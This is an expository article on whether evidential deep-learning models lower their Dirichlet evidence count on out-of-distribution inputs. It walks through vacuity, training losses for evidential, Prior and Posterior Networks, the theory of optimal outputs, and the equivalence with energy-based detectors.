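# Out-of-distribution detection with evidential models: does the evidence count fall on unfamiliar inputs?

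## What the evidence count is and what it is expected to show

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution that produced a model's training data. A network trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of object assigns one of those ten labels to any image, and nobody can tell from the label alone that the image shows something else. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024) point out in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* that such failures in medicine are silent and can lead to misdiagnosis.

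Evidential models are one proposed remedy. They output the parameters of a distribution over predictions, rather than a single prediction as an ordinary network does. Those parameters yield a number, the evidence count, which designers intend as a measure of how much support the training data give. If the count falls on unfamiliar inputs, it can serve as a warning. Computing it takes one pass through one network, whereas the main alternatives (ensembles of networks, and Bayesian networks that treat their own weights as uncertain) generally need several passes or extra parameters, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

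Researchers disagree about how well this works. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018), the paper that named the approach, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir claimed "unprecedented success" at detecting OOD inputs. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024), Shen, Ryu and colleagues concluded that the methods can work as OOD detectors even though their uncertainty values lack a sound statistical meaning.

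### What a softmax classifier leaves out

An ordinary classifier ends in the softmax function. For each input the network computes one real number per class, the logit $z_k$, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

For three classes with logits 3, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding 10 to every logit multiplies each exponential by about 22,000, but the probabilities do not change because this factor cancels between numerator and denominator. Softmax keeps only the ratios between the classes, so it discards any information that the overall size of the outputs may have carried about how well the training data covered the input.

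Sensoy and colleagues illustrate the problem by rotating a handwritten digit 1 in steps and classifying it with LeNet, a small image network. LeNet classifies the digit as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with quite high softmax probabilities for these wrong answers. This example covers only one image and one network, and the softmax formula does not force a high probability on an unfamiliar input. A softmax classifier could in principle return 0.1 for each of the ten digits. But even that output would be hard to interpret, because it could come from an ambiguous input or from one unlike anything in the training data.

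### Evidence, the Dirichlet distribution and vacuity

The Dirichlet distribution can represent that difference. It is a distribution over lists of class probabilities, so that a single draw from it is a whole list, such as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). For $K$ classes it has $K$ positive parameters $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$, and its density is

$$\mathrm{Dir}(p;\alpha) \propto \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{\alpha_k - 1}$$

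When every parameter is 1, all the exponents are zero, so the density is flat and every list of probabilities is equally likely. Scaling up all the parameters by the same factor concentrates the density more tightly around its mean.

The Dirichlet parameters behave like counts. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) goes through the standard Bayesian calculation, in which an observer starts with parameters $\alpha_k$, sees $N_k$ examples of class $k$, and ends with a Dirichlet whose parameters are $\alpha_k + N_k$. For example, if an urn may hold balls of ten colours, someone who starts from the flat distribution and draws 40 balls, all red, ends with a parameter of 41 for red and 1 for each other colour.

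An evidential classifier keeps this arithmetic and drops the urn. The designer replaces softmax with a function that never returns a negative number (ReLU, for instance, turns negative values into zero) and reads the $K$ outputs as evidence $e_k$ for each class. The rest follows:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k, \qquad \hat{p}_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad \text{vacuity} = \frac{K}{S}$$

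$S$ is the Dirichlet strength, and the evidence count is the sum of the $e_k$, which equals $S - K$. The predicted probability $\hat{p}_k$ is the mean of the Dirichlet. Vacuity equals 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence grows.

The network computes 40 units of evidence from its weights in the same way that it would compute a logit, without counting any examples. Whether the 40 has any relation to the number of similar training examples depends on how training shaped those weights. Much of the dispute about these models is over whether "evidence" is an accurate name for this output.

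The term "evidential" comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of Bayesian probability that assigns "belief mass" to sets of possible answers. Mass on the set of all answers means "I do not know". Subjective logic, which builds on this theory, expresses these belief masses as a Dirichlet distribution. In the version that Sensoy and colleagues use, each class receives belief $b_k = e_k/S$, and the remaining mass $u = K/S$ is called the vacuity. The beliefs and the vacuity sum to one.

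There is some freedom here that the simple formulas hide. In the general form that Gao and colleagues give, an opinion also includes a base rate $a_k$, the probability of class $k$ before any evidence, and the conversion to a Dirichlet uses a positive prior weight $W$:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{b_k W}{u} + a_k W$$

*Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) also explains that opinions and Dirichlet distributions match one to one only when $a_k$ and $W$ are fixed. Summing the formula over the classes gives $u = W/S$. The usual choice, $a_k = 1/K$ and $W = K$, gives $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$ and a vacuity of $K/S$. A vacuity of 0.2 therefore has no absolute meaning, and because $K$ is in the numerator, comparisons between tasks with different numbers of classes can mislead.

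### The same amount of evidence, two different predictions

Two inputs can have the same evidence count but very different predictions. In a ten-class example from Sensoy and colleagues, the network outputs 40 units of evidence on one class and none on the others. If it outputs 4 units on each of the ten classes for another input, the evidence count is also 40, so both inputs have $S = 50$ and a vacuity of $10/50 = 0.2$. The predicted probabilities for the first input are $41/50 = 0.82$ for one class and 0.02 for each of the others, while those for the second are $5/50 = 0.1$ for every class.

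An input with no evidence also gets 0.1 for every class, but with $S = 10$ and a vacuity of 1. In the urn example, 40 draws with four of each colour are decent evidence that the colours are evenly mixed, while zero draws give no information about the mix. The uncertainty from an even mix is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and more data would not remove it. OOD detection needs a signal for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, as when nothing has been drawn from the urn, and which more data should reduce.

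Papers on evidential models use at least five scores for this purpose, and not all of them measure the evidence count. The table gives their values for the three inputs. The entropies and mutual information are in nats (units based on the natural logarithm) and come from the closed-form formulas that Ulmer and colleagues collect.

| Score | 40 units on one class | 4 units on each class | No evidence |
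|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuity | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Maximum probability | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.87 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Mutual information | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Differential entropy | −26.2 | −17.0 | −12.8 |

For a fixed $K$, vacuity depends only on the evidence count. Maximum probability is the largest $\hat{p}_k$, and a low value is taken as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Predictive entropy, $-\sum_k \hat{p}_k \ln \hat{p}_k$, is highest when all classes are equally probable. Maximum probability and predictive entropy use only the predicted probabilities, so neither can distinguish evenly spread evidence from no evidence.

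Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual probability lists that the Dirichlet generates. It measures how much the lists disagree. For given proportions, it shrinks towards zero as $S$ grows, which is why the two inputs with 40 units have almost the same mutual information. Differential entropy measures the spread of the Dirichlet density and is highest when the density is flat. It depends on both the count and how the evidence is divided between classes, which is why it can be −26.2 for one input and −17.0 for another with the same count.

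Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, show on artificial data why the choice of uncertainty measure matters. They generated points from three clusters, one per class, and also trained the network on examples of unfamiliar inputs. When the clusters were well separated, entropy and differential entropy were both low near the data and high elsewhere. When they overlapped heavily, entropy was high both in the overlap and far from the data, while differential entropy stayed low over the whole region of the training data and rose outside it.

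Entropy does depend partly on the count in an evidential model, though, because the 1 that the formula adds to every $e_k$ pulls predictions based on little evidence towards an even split. With a total of $E$ units of evidence, no class can have a predicted probability above $(E+1)/(E+K)$, so 4 units in a ten-class problem cap the maximum at $5/14$, or 0.36. A very low count guarantees high entropy, but plentiful evidence spread across the classes can also produce it. Higher entropy on unfamiliar inputs is therefore not enough to show that the count fell.

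In the founding paper, Sensoy and colleagues define uncertainty as $K/S$ but compare all the methods by entropy, to be fair to rival methods that have no $K/S$. This is sensible, but it tests the evidence count only indirectly.

### The hypothesis

Experiments have to test the claim that the evidence count is high on familiar inputs and low on unfamiliar ones. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, give a recent version: high evidence for the correct class, low evidence for every other class, and high vacuity on unseen or OOD inputs. In use, the system raises an alarm when vacuity passes a preset threshold. *Evidential Spectrum-Aware Contrastive Learning for OOD Detection in Dynamic Graphs* (2025) gives 0.5 as an example, which corresponds to an evidence count of 10 with ten classes and the usual prior weight.

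In their survey, Ulmer and colleagues test an evidential network on the Iris dataset, which contains measurements of three flower species. For a test point where two species overlap, the network placed its density between those two. For a point in an empty region, roughly equidistant from all three clusters, its density was almost uniform, whereas an ensemble of 50 networks still favoured two of the species. The evidential network therefore behaved as intended on this simple problem. However, they warn that ordinary training does not encourage Dirichlet networks to behave this way, which is why researchers have developed so many special loss functions.

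Researchers also disagree about what the count should do on familiar inputs that are hard to classify. When classes overlap, Malinin and Gales want a sharp Dirichlet centred on the even split, which means a high count, such as 4 units on each of ten classes. Sensoy and colleagues prefer the total evidence to shrink to zero for any sample the network cannot classify correctly. Pandey and colleagues say difficult samples should receive zero evidence, as should novel and OOD ones. Under these last two designs, a low count means that an input is unfamiliar or difficult, so a detector that flags low counts will also flag difficult familiar inputs, even if training succeeds completely. Hong and colleagues object on similar grounds to treating uncertainty estimation and OOD detection as interchangeable, because both familiar and unfamiliar inputs can produce high uncertainty.

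### Near and far OOD, and the scoring of detectors

Whether an input counts as OOD depends on the task. In an example from Hong and colleagues, a known object against a new background should count as OOD for a network that identifies scenes but not for one that identifies objects. Near OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, and far OOD inputs differ from it grossly. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten object classes, Malinin and Gales consider street-view house numbers quite different. They consider TinyImageNet, another collection of real objects, closer and therefore a more impressive test. McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, makes a similar distinction for language models trained on one set of science questions, treating another set of science questions as near and mathematics questions as far.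 There is no agreed boundary between near and far, and a result on far OOD inputs is weak evidence about near ones.

Most papers report a detector's performance as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. As McNamara stresses, AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores. A model can therefore reach 1 even if its vacuity is 0.01 on familiar inputs and 0.02 on unfamiliar ones. The evidence count does fall in that case, but a detector that flags inputs with vacuity above 0.5 would flag none of them.

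The other common figure is AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on the mix of inputs in the test. Guessing scores the base rate, which is the share of test inputs that belong to the class the detector is trying to pick out, so an AUPR is nearly impossible to interpret without it. Malinin and Gales balanced OOD and familiar images in their handwriting test, so guessing scores 0.5. One of McNamara's set-ups treats the familiar questions as the class to pick out, and guessing there scores 0.299 with one OOD set and 0.174 with another.

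The same dependence on the mix matters more once a detector is in use, because unfamiliar inputs may then be rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 80% of them while raising false alarms on 10% of the familiar ones. It raises 80 true alarms and 990 false ones, so only about 7.5% of its alarms are correct. On a balanced benchmark, 89% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Its AUROC would be about 0.93 if both groups of scores followed normal curves of equal width. The false-alarm rate would have to drop to about 0.8% for half of the alarms to be correct at the original mix, with the detector still catching 80% of unfamiliar inputs.

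## How models are trained to report little evidence on unfamiliar inputs

Whether a detector can reach such a low false-alarm rate depends on how training shapes the evidence count. Replacing softmax with a non-negative output lets a network output an evidence count, but the network could still assign 40 units of evidence to every image.

Researchers have taken three main approaches to training models to report little evidence on unfamiliar inputs. Sensoy and colleagues train on familiar data alone and penalise evidence for wrong classes. Malinin and Gales add unfamiliar examples and train the model to report no evidence for them. *Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) computes the evidence count from an estimate of how densely the training data surround an input.

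### Training on familiar data alone

Sensoy and colleagues need only the training set of an ordinary classifier, which consists of inputs and their correct classes. The loss for each input is the squared distance between the correct answer and a list of class probabilities, averaged over all the lists that the network's Dirichlet generates. If $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, this average splits into two sums:

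$$L = \sum_k (y_k - \hat{p}_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{\hat{p}_k(1-\hat{p}_k)}{S+1}$$

The first sum is the squared error of the mean prediction. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet, which shrinks as $S$ grows. Sensoy and colleagues prove that each class's variance is always smaller than its error, so fitting the data takes priority. They also prove that the error falls when the network adds evidence to the correct class or removes evidence from the wrong class that has the most.

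They derived two other losses from the same Dirichlet, both based on the logarithm of the correct class's probability. They preferred the squared error because the logarithmic losses produced excessively high belief masses and less stable results. They left the theoretical explanation for this to future work.

The squared error tolerates some evidence for wrong classes as long as the correct class has much more. To discourage this "misleading" evidence, they add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The penalty resets the correct class's parameter to 1, which removes the evidence for that class, and measures how far the resulting Dirichlet is from the flat one:

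$$\lambda_t\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde{\alpha})\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big], \qquad \tilde{\alpha}_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for the correct class} \\ \alpha_k & \text{for every other class} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a three-class network outputs 6, 1 and 0 units of evidence and the first class is correct. The Dirichlet parameters are 7, 2 and 1, so $S = 10$ and the predicted probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The error is $0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.14$, and the variance is $(0.21 + 0.16 + 0.09)/11 = 0.042$. For the penalty, the parameters become 1, 2 and 1, and the divergence of this Dirichlet from the flat one is $\ln 3 - 5/6 = 0.265$. With the penalty at full weight ($\lambda_t = 1$), the loss is 0.447. The table compares this with three other cases.

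| Evidence | Correct class | Error | Variance | KL penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 0 | First | 0.140 | 0.042 | 0.265 | 0.447 |
| 6, 0, 0 | First | 0.074 | 0.037 | 0 | 0.111 |
| 6, 1, 0 | Second | 1.140 | 0.042 | 1.725 | 2.907 |
| 0, 0, 0 | Any | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.833 |

More than half of the loss in the first row comes from the penalty on one unit of misleading evidence. In the third row, the network has misclassified the input, and its loss is more than three times what it would be with no evidence. If the network can find no support for the correct class in an input, zero evidence gives the lowest loss, as Sensoy and colleagues intended.

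The weight $\lambda_t$ equals $\min(1, t/10)$, where $t$ is the current epoch number (an epoch is one pass through the training data), so it rises from 0.1 in epoch 1 to 1 in epoch 10 and stays there. It starts small because the network initially misclassifies many samples that it could later learn to classify correctly, and a strong penalty might drive their evidence to zero too soon. For the misclassified input in the table, reducing the evidence to zero would lower the loss by 0.52 in epoch 1, but by 2.07 from epoch 10 onwards.

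This loss has no target for the amount of correct evidence. If the network outputs 6 units for the correct class and none for the others, the loss is 0.111. With 60 units it falls to 0.0025, and with 600 to about 0.00003. More correct evidence always lowers the loss on an unambiguous sample, whether the training set contains ten similar examples or ten thousand. The count therefore depends on factors such as the length of training and the limits of the network, so "amount of support collected from data" describes it only loosely.

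The loss does not directly constrain the network's output on unfamiliar inputs. Every term in it requires a correct class, and the proofs about the error cover only samples with known labels. Low evidence on unfamiliar inputs therefore has to come from generalisation. The network learns to output little evidence for training samples it cannot fit, and the hope is that it will do the same for unfamiliar inputs.

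A network that outputs evidence only when it detects patterns typical of a class should output little for an image without such patterns. But unfamiliar images can share patterns with familiar ones. Sensoy and colleagues describe a network that learns to treat a large circle as evidence for the digit 0. Training on a counterexample, such as a 6 with the same circle, should reduce the evidence that the circle produces. When counterexamples are scarce, however, reducing that evidence can raise the total loss, so some misleading evidence may remain. A training set of digits contains no letters, so it has no counterexample to stop the network from assigning plenty of evidence for 0 to a letter O.

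### Training with examples of unfamiliar data

Malinin and Gales supply the missing counterexamples by adding unfamiliar inputs to the training set of a model they call a Prior Network. The model computes each Dirichlet parameter as the exponential of a logit, $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, so the mean of the Dirichlet equals the softmax probabilities. Any softmax classifier can therefore serve as a Prior Network, but the usual loss depends only on those probabilities, so ordinary training leaves the Dirichlet's strength undetermined.

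Malinin and Gales fix the strength by giving the network a whole Dirichlet to match for each input. For familiar inputs the target is sharp and centred on the correct class. For outliers, meaning the unfamiliar inputs in the training set, the target is flat. In the notation of Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\Big[D\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\beta^{(y)}), \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\big)\Big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[D\big(\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1), \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\big)\Big]$$

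Here $D$ is a KL divergence, $\gamma$ is the weight on the outliers, and the target $\beta^{(y)}$ is $\beta + 1$ for the correct class and 1 for every other class. This trains the network to output $\beta$ units of evidence for the correct class of a familiar input, none for the other classes, and none for any class of an outlier.

The researcher chooses $\beta$ by hand. Malinin and Gales use $\beta = 100$ for CIFAR-10, which gives a target strength of 110 and a target vacuity of about 0.09. They use $\beta = 1{,}000$ for handwritten digits and house numbers. The target for a class is the same whether the training set contains 50 examples of it or 5,000, so the evidence count is a designed signal of familiarity, not a count of training examples.

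The KL divergence is not symmetric, so its direction can affect what the network learns. The original Prior Network uses the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}[\text{target}\,\|\,\text{model}]$, which becomes very large if the model has almost no density where the target has plenty. The later version uses the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}[\text{model}\,\|\,\text{target}]$, which penalises the model for placing density where the target has little. Both directions lead to the same result if the network can match one fixed target exactly, but to different results when similar inputs carry different labels.

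In a three-class problem with $\beta = 100$, inputs that belong to the first class half of the time and to the second class the other half have two targets, Dir(101, 1, 1) and Dir(1, 101, 1). The forward divergence averages the two densities into a target with two separate peaks. A single Dirichlet can cover both peaks only by spreading out, and the best fit has parameters of about 0.28, 0.28 and 0.17. Its strength is about 0.73, whereas the flat target for outliers has a strength of 3. The network would thus report less support for an ambiguous but familiar input than for an outlier.

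The reverse divergence averages the parameters instead. The combined target is Dir(51, 51, 1), which has a strength of 103 and is centred on an even split between the first two classes. The evidence count is still 100, as it is for an unambiguous familiar input. Malinin and Gales want this behaviour when classes overlap.

Malinin and Gales compared the two losses on the overlapping version of their three artificial clusters, using outliers from a thin shell around the data. With the forward loss, mutual information was higher along the boundaries between the classes than outside the data. With the reverse loss, it was low inside the data and high outside, as they intended. Without an auxiliary loss, the forward loss also made ordinary classification worse, with an error rate of 14.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.5% for the reverse loss and 8.0% for a standard network.

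The same averaging determines the count where familiar data and outliers mix. If both are equally common in some region, the reverse loss has a target of 50 units of evidence there when $\gamma = 1$ and about 9 when $\gamma = 10$. The outlier weight $\gamma$, which the researcher also has to choose, therefore affects how quickly the count falls at the edge of the familiar data.

Choosing which outliers to use is harder. Malinin and Gales acknowledge that the true distribution of unfamiliar inputs is unknown and that no samples from it are available. For the digits, they generated substitutes with factor analysis, a simple statistical model of the images, and increased its variance to push the generated images towards the edge of the familiar region. They considered finding a similar method for more complex images beyond the scope of their work, so they used other datasets instead. They used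 CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers for a network trained on house numbers, and CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of different objects, for one trained on CIFAR-10. In their later paper, they warn that a poor choice of outliers can limit detection on complex datasets.

Charpentier and colleagues raise the stronger objection that no finite set of examples can represent everything outside the training distribution. The flat target constrains the network on the outliers in the training set and presumably on similar inputs. Elsewhere the Dirichlet parameters can take any value, so an unfamiliar input of another kind can still receive a very high count. The exponential output also allows parameters below 1, which would mean negative evidence and, if all of them were below 1, a vacuity above 1. Charpentier and colleagues note that the reverse loss discourages such values but does not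 rule them out.

These objections argue only against a guarantee, and experiments are needed to show how far training on a varied set of outliers generalises in practice. Collecting those outliers is harder in some applications than in others. A hospital can easily collect photographs of the wrong body part, but it cannot collect examples of a scanner fault that has never occurred.

### Computing the count from a density

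Posterior Network removes the need for outliers by changing where the count comes from. It uses the number of training examples in each class and an estimate of how likely that class is to produce an input like the one at hand. The calculation starts with an encoder, a neural network that compresses the input $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in what machine-learning researchers call the latent space. For each class $k$, the model learns a probability density $p(z \mid k)$ over that space. If the training set contains $N_k$ examples of class $k$, then

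$$\alpha_k = 1 + N_k\,p(z \mid k)$$

The 1 is the flat prior, and the rest is the evidence for class $k$. For a class with $N_k = 5{,}000$ examples, a density of 0.01 gives 50 pseudo-observations, while a density of 0.000001 gives 0.005. In a ten-class problem, an input with 50 pseudo-observations for one class and almost none for the others has a vacuity of $10/60$, or 0.17. If all ten classes have 5,000 examples and a density of 0.000001 at the input's position, the total evidence is 0.05 pseudo-observations and the vacuity is 0.995.

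The densities come from normalizing flows. A normalizing flow describes a complicated distribution as a distorted version of a simple one, such as the bell-shaped normal distribution. An invertible function $g$ maps each point $z$ to a point in the simple distribution, and the density at $z$ is

$$p(z) = p_0\big(g(z)\big)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial g}{\partial z}\right|$$

where $p_0$ is the simple density. The determinant corrects for stretching. If the distortion makes a one-dimensional distribution twice as wide, for example, the density has to be half as high so that the total probability remains 1. Training adjusts $g$ until the density is high where the examples lie. Charpentier and colleagues chose radial flows, which expand or contract space around a reference point and add only 80 parameters per class. Mixtures of normal distributions also worked reasonably well, but flows generally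 performed better.

Because each density integrates to 1, the evidence for a class integrates to $N_k$ over the latent space. Charpentier and colleagues call this total a certainty budget. With a budget of 5,000, the evidence count for a class can be 50 or more over a volume of at most 100. Raising the evidence around the training examples lowers it elsewhere, so the model can learn to output little evidence in empty regions without training on outliers. But the budget does not limit the count at a single point, because a density can be arbitrarily high over a small enough volume.

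Charpentier and colleagues train the encoder and the flows together. Their loss consists of the expected logarithmic loss for the correct class, minus a small multiple of the Dirichlet's entropy:

$$L = \psi(S) - \psi(\alpha_y) - \lambda H\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\big]$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large values, $\alpha_y$ is the parameter of the correct class, and $\lambda$ is $10^{-5}$ in their experiments. The first two terms together are one of the losses that Sensoy and colleagues rejected for producing excessive belief. The entropy term favours spread-out distributions, but at this weight it limits evidence only weakly, and the budget is what limits evidence away from the training data.

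However, the budget applies to the latent space, not to the inputs. The encoder can map any number of inputs to the same point, and they all then receive the same count. If it maps an unfamiliar image to a place where familiar images are common, the density is high and so is the evidence. This failure is called feature collapse. Since the loss uses only familiar data, no term in it rewards the encoder for keeping unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones. Charpentier and colleagues criticise Prior Networks for having no bound on total evidence over all possible inputs, but Posterior Networks have no such bound either.

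There are good reasons to estimate densities in a latent space rather than on pixels. Density estimation is difficult in high dimensions, and generative models that work directly on pixels have failed to tell house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs. A classifier's encoder discards most of the irrelevant detail, but the features that separate cats from dogs may not separate either of them from an X-ray.

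The number of pseudo-observations is also tied less closely to the number of training examples than the formula suggests, because a density depends on the scale of the coordinates. Doubling every coordinate of a ten-dimensional latent space divides the density by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, which would turn 50 pseudo-observations into about 0.05 even though the training data are the same. Posterior Network controls the scale of the encoder's outputs by standardising them with batch normalization. Charpentier and colleagues added this step to stabilise training, since it helps the outputs fall where the flows have density.

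Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, simplify the design by using a single density for all classes. The evidence count is $n = N_H\,p(z)$, where $N_H$ is a certainty budget that they scale with the number of latent dimensions to help the density cover larger volumes. This makes the budget partly a design choice, and so weakens the connection with the number of training examples. A separate linear layer predicts the class probabilities $\chi$, and the model combines them with the prior probabilities in proportion to the evidence:

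$$\hat{p} = \frac{n_{\text{prior}}\,\chi_{\text{prior}} + n\,\chi}{n_{\text{prior}} + n}$$

Suppose there are ten classes, the flat prior is worth 10 pseudo-observations, and the linear layer gives one class a probability of 0.9. If $n = 50$, the final probability is $(1 + 45)/60 = 0.77$. If $n = 0.05$, it is 0.104, barely above the prior value of 0.1. The linear layer can therefore assign a high probability to the wrong class on an unfamiliar input without much effect on the prediction, as long as the density there is low.

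Separating the evidence count from the prediction also lets the same method handle regression and count data, where $n$ is still the number of pseudo-observations. Charpentier and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the encoder and the density, the evidence approaches zero for almost any input as the input moves infinitely far from the training data.

Shen and colleagues prove that several of the losses behind these designs are equivalent. They consider it more important whether training includes outliers and whether the network outputs its Dirichlet parameters directly or derives them from a density. The table compares the designs on these two points.

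| Design | Data needed | Source of the count | Constraint on unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data alone (Sensoy and colleagues) | Labelled familiar data | Direct output, with no target amount | None |
| Prior Networks (Malinin and Gales) | Labelled familiar data and outliers | Direct output, trained towards a hand-picked amount | Flat target, on the chosen outliers only |
| Density-based counts (Charpentier and colleagues) | Labelled familiar data | Class size, or a chosen budget, multiplied by a density | Fixed total over the latent space, but not over the inputs |

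## Theory: what the training objective fixes and what it leaves open

Because several of these losses are equivalent, one calculation gives the best output for all of them. Shen and colleagues did this calculation for Prior Networks with the reverse divergence, for both density-based designs, and for Belief Matching, a method that trains a direct output on familiar data alone. The loss fixes the evidence count on familiar inputs at a number the designer chose, regardless of the training set's size, but it does not determine the count on unfamiliar inputs unless training includes outliers.

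### The best possible output

For an input $x$, let $\eta_k$ be the true probability of class $k$. If the same input turned up many times, a share $\eta_k$ of its labels would be $k$. When the network outputs the Dirichlet $q$, the average loss over those labels is

$$\sum_k \eta_k\,\mathbb{E}_q[-\ln p_k] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big]$$

The first term is low when $q$ gives high probability to the classes that occur. The second term is a regularizer that keeps $q$ close to the flat prior, and the designer picks its weight $\lambda$. Both terms are averages of logarithms over $q$, so they combine into a single divergence:

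$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1+\nu\eta_1,\dots,1+\nu\eta_K)\big] + \text{constant}, \qquad \nu = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

The divergence is lowest when the two distributions match, so the best parameters are $\alpha_k = 1 + \nu\eta_k$, or $\alpha_0 + \nu\eta$ for a general prior $\alpha_0$. This is the class-label case of Theorem 5.1 in Shen and colleagues. With $\nu = 100$, the same formula gives Dir(51, 51, 1), the target for an evenly mixed input in a reverse Prior Network.

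Suppose there are three classes with true probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and $\nu = 100$. The best parameters are 91, 11 and 1, which gives $S = 103$. An input equally likely to belong to any of the three classes gets 34.3 for each, and again $S = 103$. Since the true probabilities sum to one, the evidence count is always $\nu$. The size of the training set does not appear in the formula, so adding training examples does not change the target.

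The table shows how the results for the first input change when the designer changes $\lambda$. Mutual information is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty here. Expected entropy, the average entropy of the probability lists that the Dirichlet generates, is the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Both are in nats.

| $\lambda$ | Best parameters | Vacuity | Mutual information | Expected entropy |
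|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10, 2, 1 | 0.23 | 0.068 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 91, 11, 1 | 0.029 | 0.009 | 0.38 |
| 0.001 | 901, 101, 1 | 0.003 | 0.0009 | 0.33 |

All three rows have the same label noise, with a true entropy of 0.325 nats, and no examples are added between them. The reported aleatoric uncertainty still falls by nearly half from the first row to the last, and the reported epistemic uncertainty falls by a factor of more than 70.

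Posterior Network's formula multiplies a density by the class size $N_k$, but training adjusts the density so that the class size cancels out at the optimum. For an unambiguous input, the loss is lowest when $N_k\,p(z \mid k)$ equals $\nu$. Charpentier and colleagues used $\lambda = 10^{-5}$, so $\nu$ is 100,000. The optimal density is then 20 for a class with 5,000 examples and 2,000 for a class with 50. A density of 20 can extend over a volume of at most 0.05, so the loss falls if the encoder packs the familiar inputs of a class tightly together, although a real model may stop well short of the optimum.

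Shen and colleagues show that the squared-error loss in their scheme also has a fixed target, though one without a simple formula. However, they penalize the divergence of the whole Dirichlet from the flat one, whereas the original loss of Sensoy and colleagues first removes the evidence for the correct class from the penalty. The result therefore does not fully apply to the original loss, which has no finite target for an unambiguous sample.

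Theorem 5.1 assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the optimum. To see whether real networks behave similarly, Shen and colleagues trained evidential models on samples of different sizes and measured accuracy and average mutual information on a held-out test set. Accuracy rose with more data, but mutual information stayed almost constant and never approached zero. Artificial two-dimensional data gave the same pattern.

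This is strong evidence against reading the count as an amount of support collected from data, because epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate. It matters less for OOD detection, because a detector compares inputs under one trained model. A count that stays the same for clear and ambiguous familiar inputs would make a good baseline, and Malinin and Gales wanted this behavior when classes overlap. But a user cannot tell from the count that a class had only a few training examples.

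### Inputs that the loss never covers

The general loss, like that of Sensoy and colleagues, has no term for inputs that never occur in training. Two networks could give the same outputs on every training photograph, and so have the same loss, while one outputs no evidence for an X-ray and the other outputs 10,000 units.

Prior Networks avoid this for the outliers in their training set, where the target is flat and $S = K$. In every other case, a fall in the count has to come from how the network's layers generalise or from a density. In Shen and colleagues' example with three clusters of points in a plane, Belief Matching could not distinguish familiar regions from unfamiliar ones. They found that adding outliers or a density mattered much more than the choice of loss. On photographs, though, Belief Matching detected unfamiliar images about as well as models with those additions. Image networks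 evidently generalise in ways that often lower the count, even though the loss doesn't require it.

### The link with energy scores

Shen and colleagues think these models are better understood as a known type of OOD detector that uses an energy score. Liu and colleagues, who proposed this detector in 2020, computed the energy from the logits of an ordinary classifier:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

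The classifier's training objective adds two penalties to the loss for predicting labels. One applies when a familiar input's energy is above a chosen level, and the other when an outlier's energy is below a second, higher level.

If an evidential model computes its parameters as $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, the sum inside the logarithm is the Dirichlet strength, so $E = -\ln S$. The target strength is about $\nu$ on familiar inputs and $K$ on outliers, so the target energy is about $-\ln \nu$ on familiar inputs and $-\ln K$ on outliers. For $\nu = 100$ and three classes, these are −4.6 and −1.1. Vacuity equals $K e^{E}$, which increases with energy, so both scores rank inputs in the same order and have the same AUROC. The two scores' rankings and AUROCs also match if the model adds 1 to each exponential, because that only adds $K$ to $S$.

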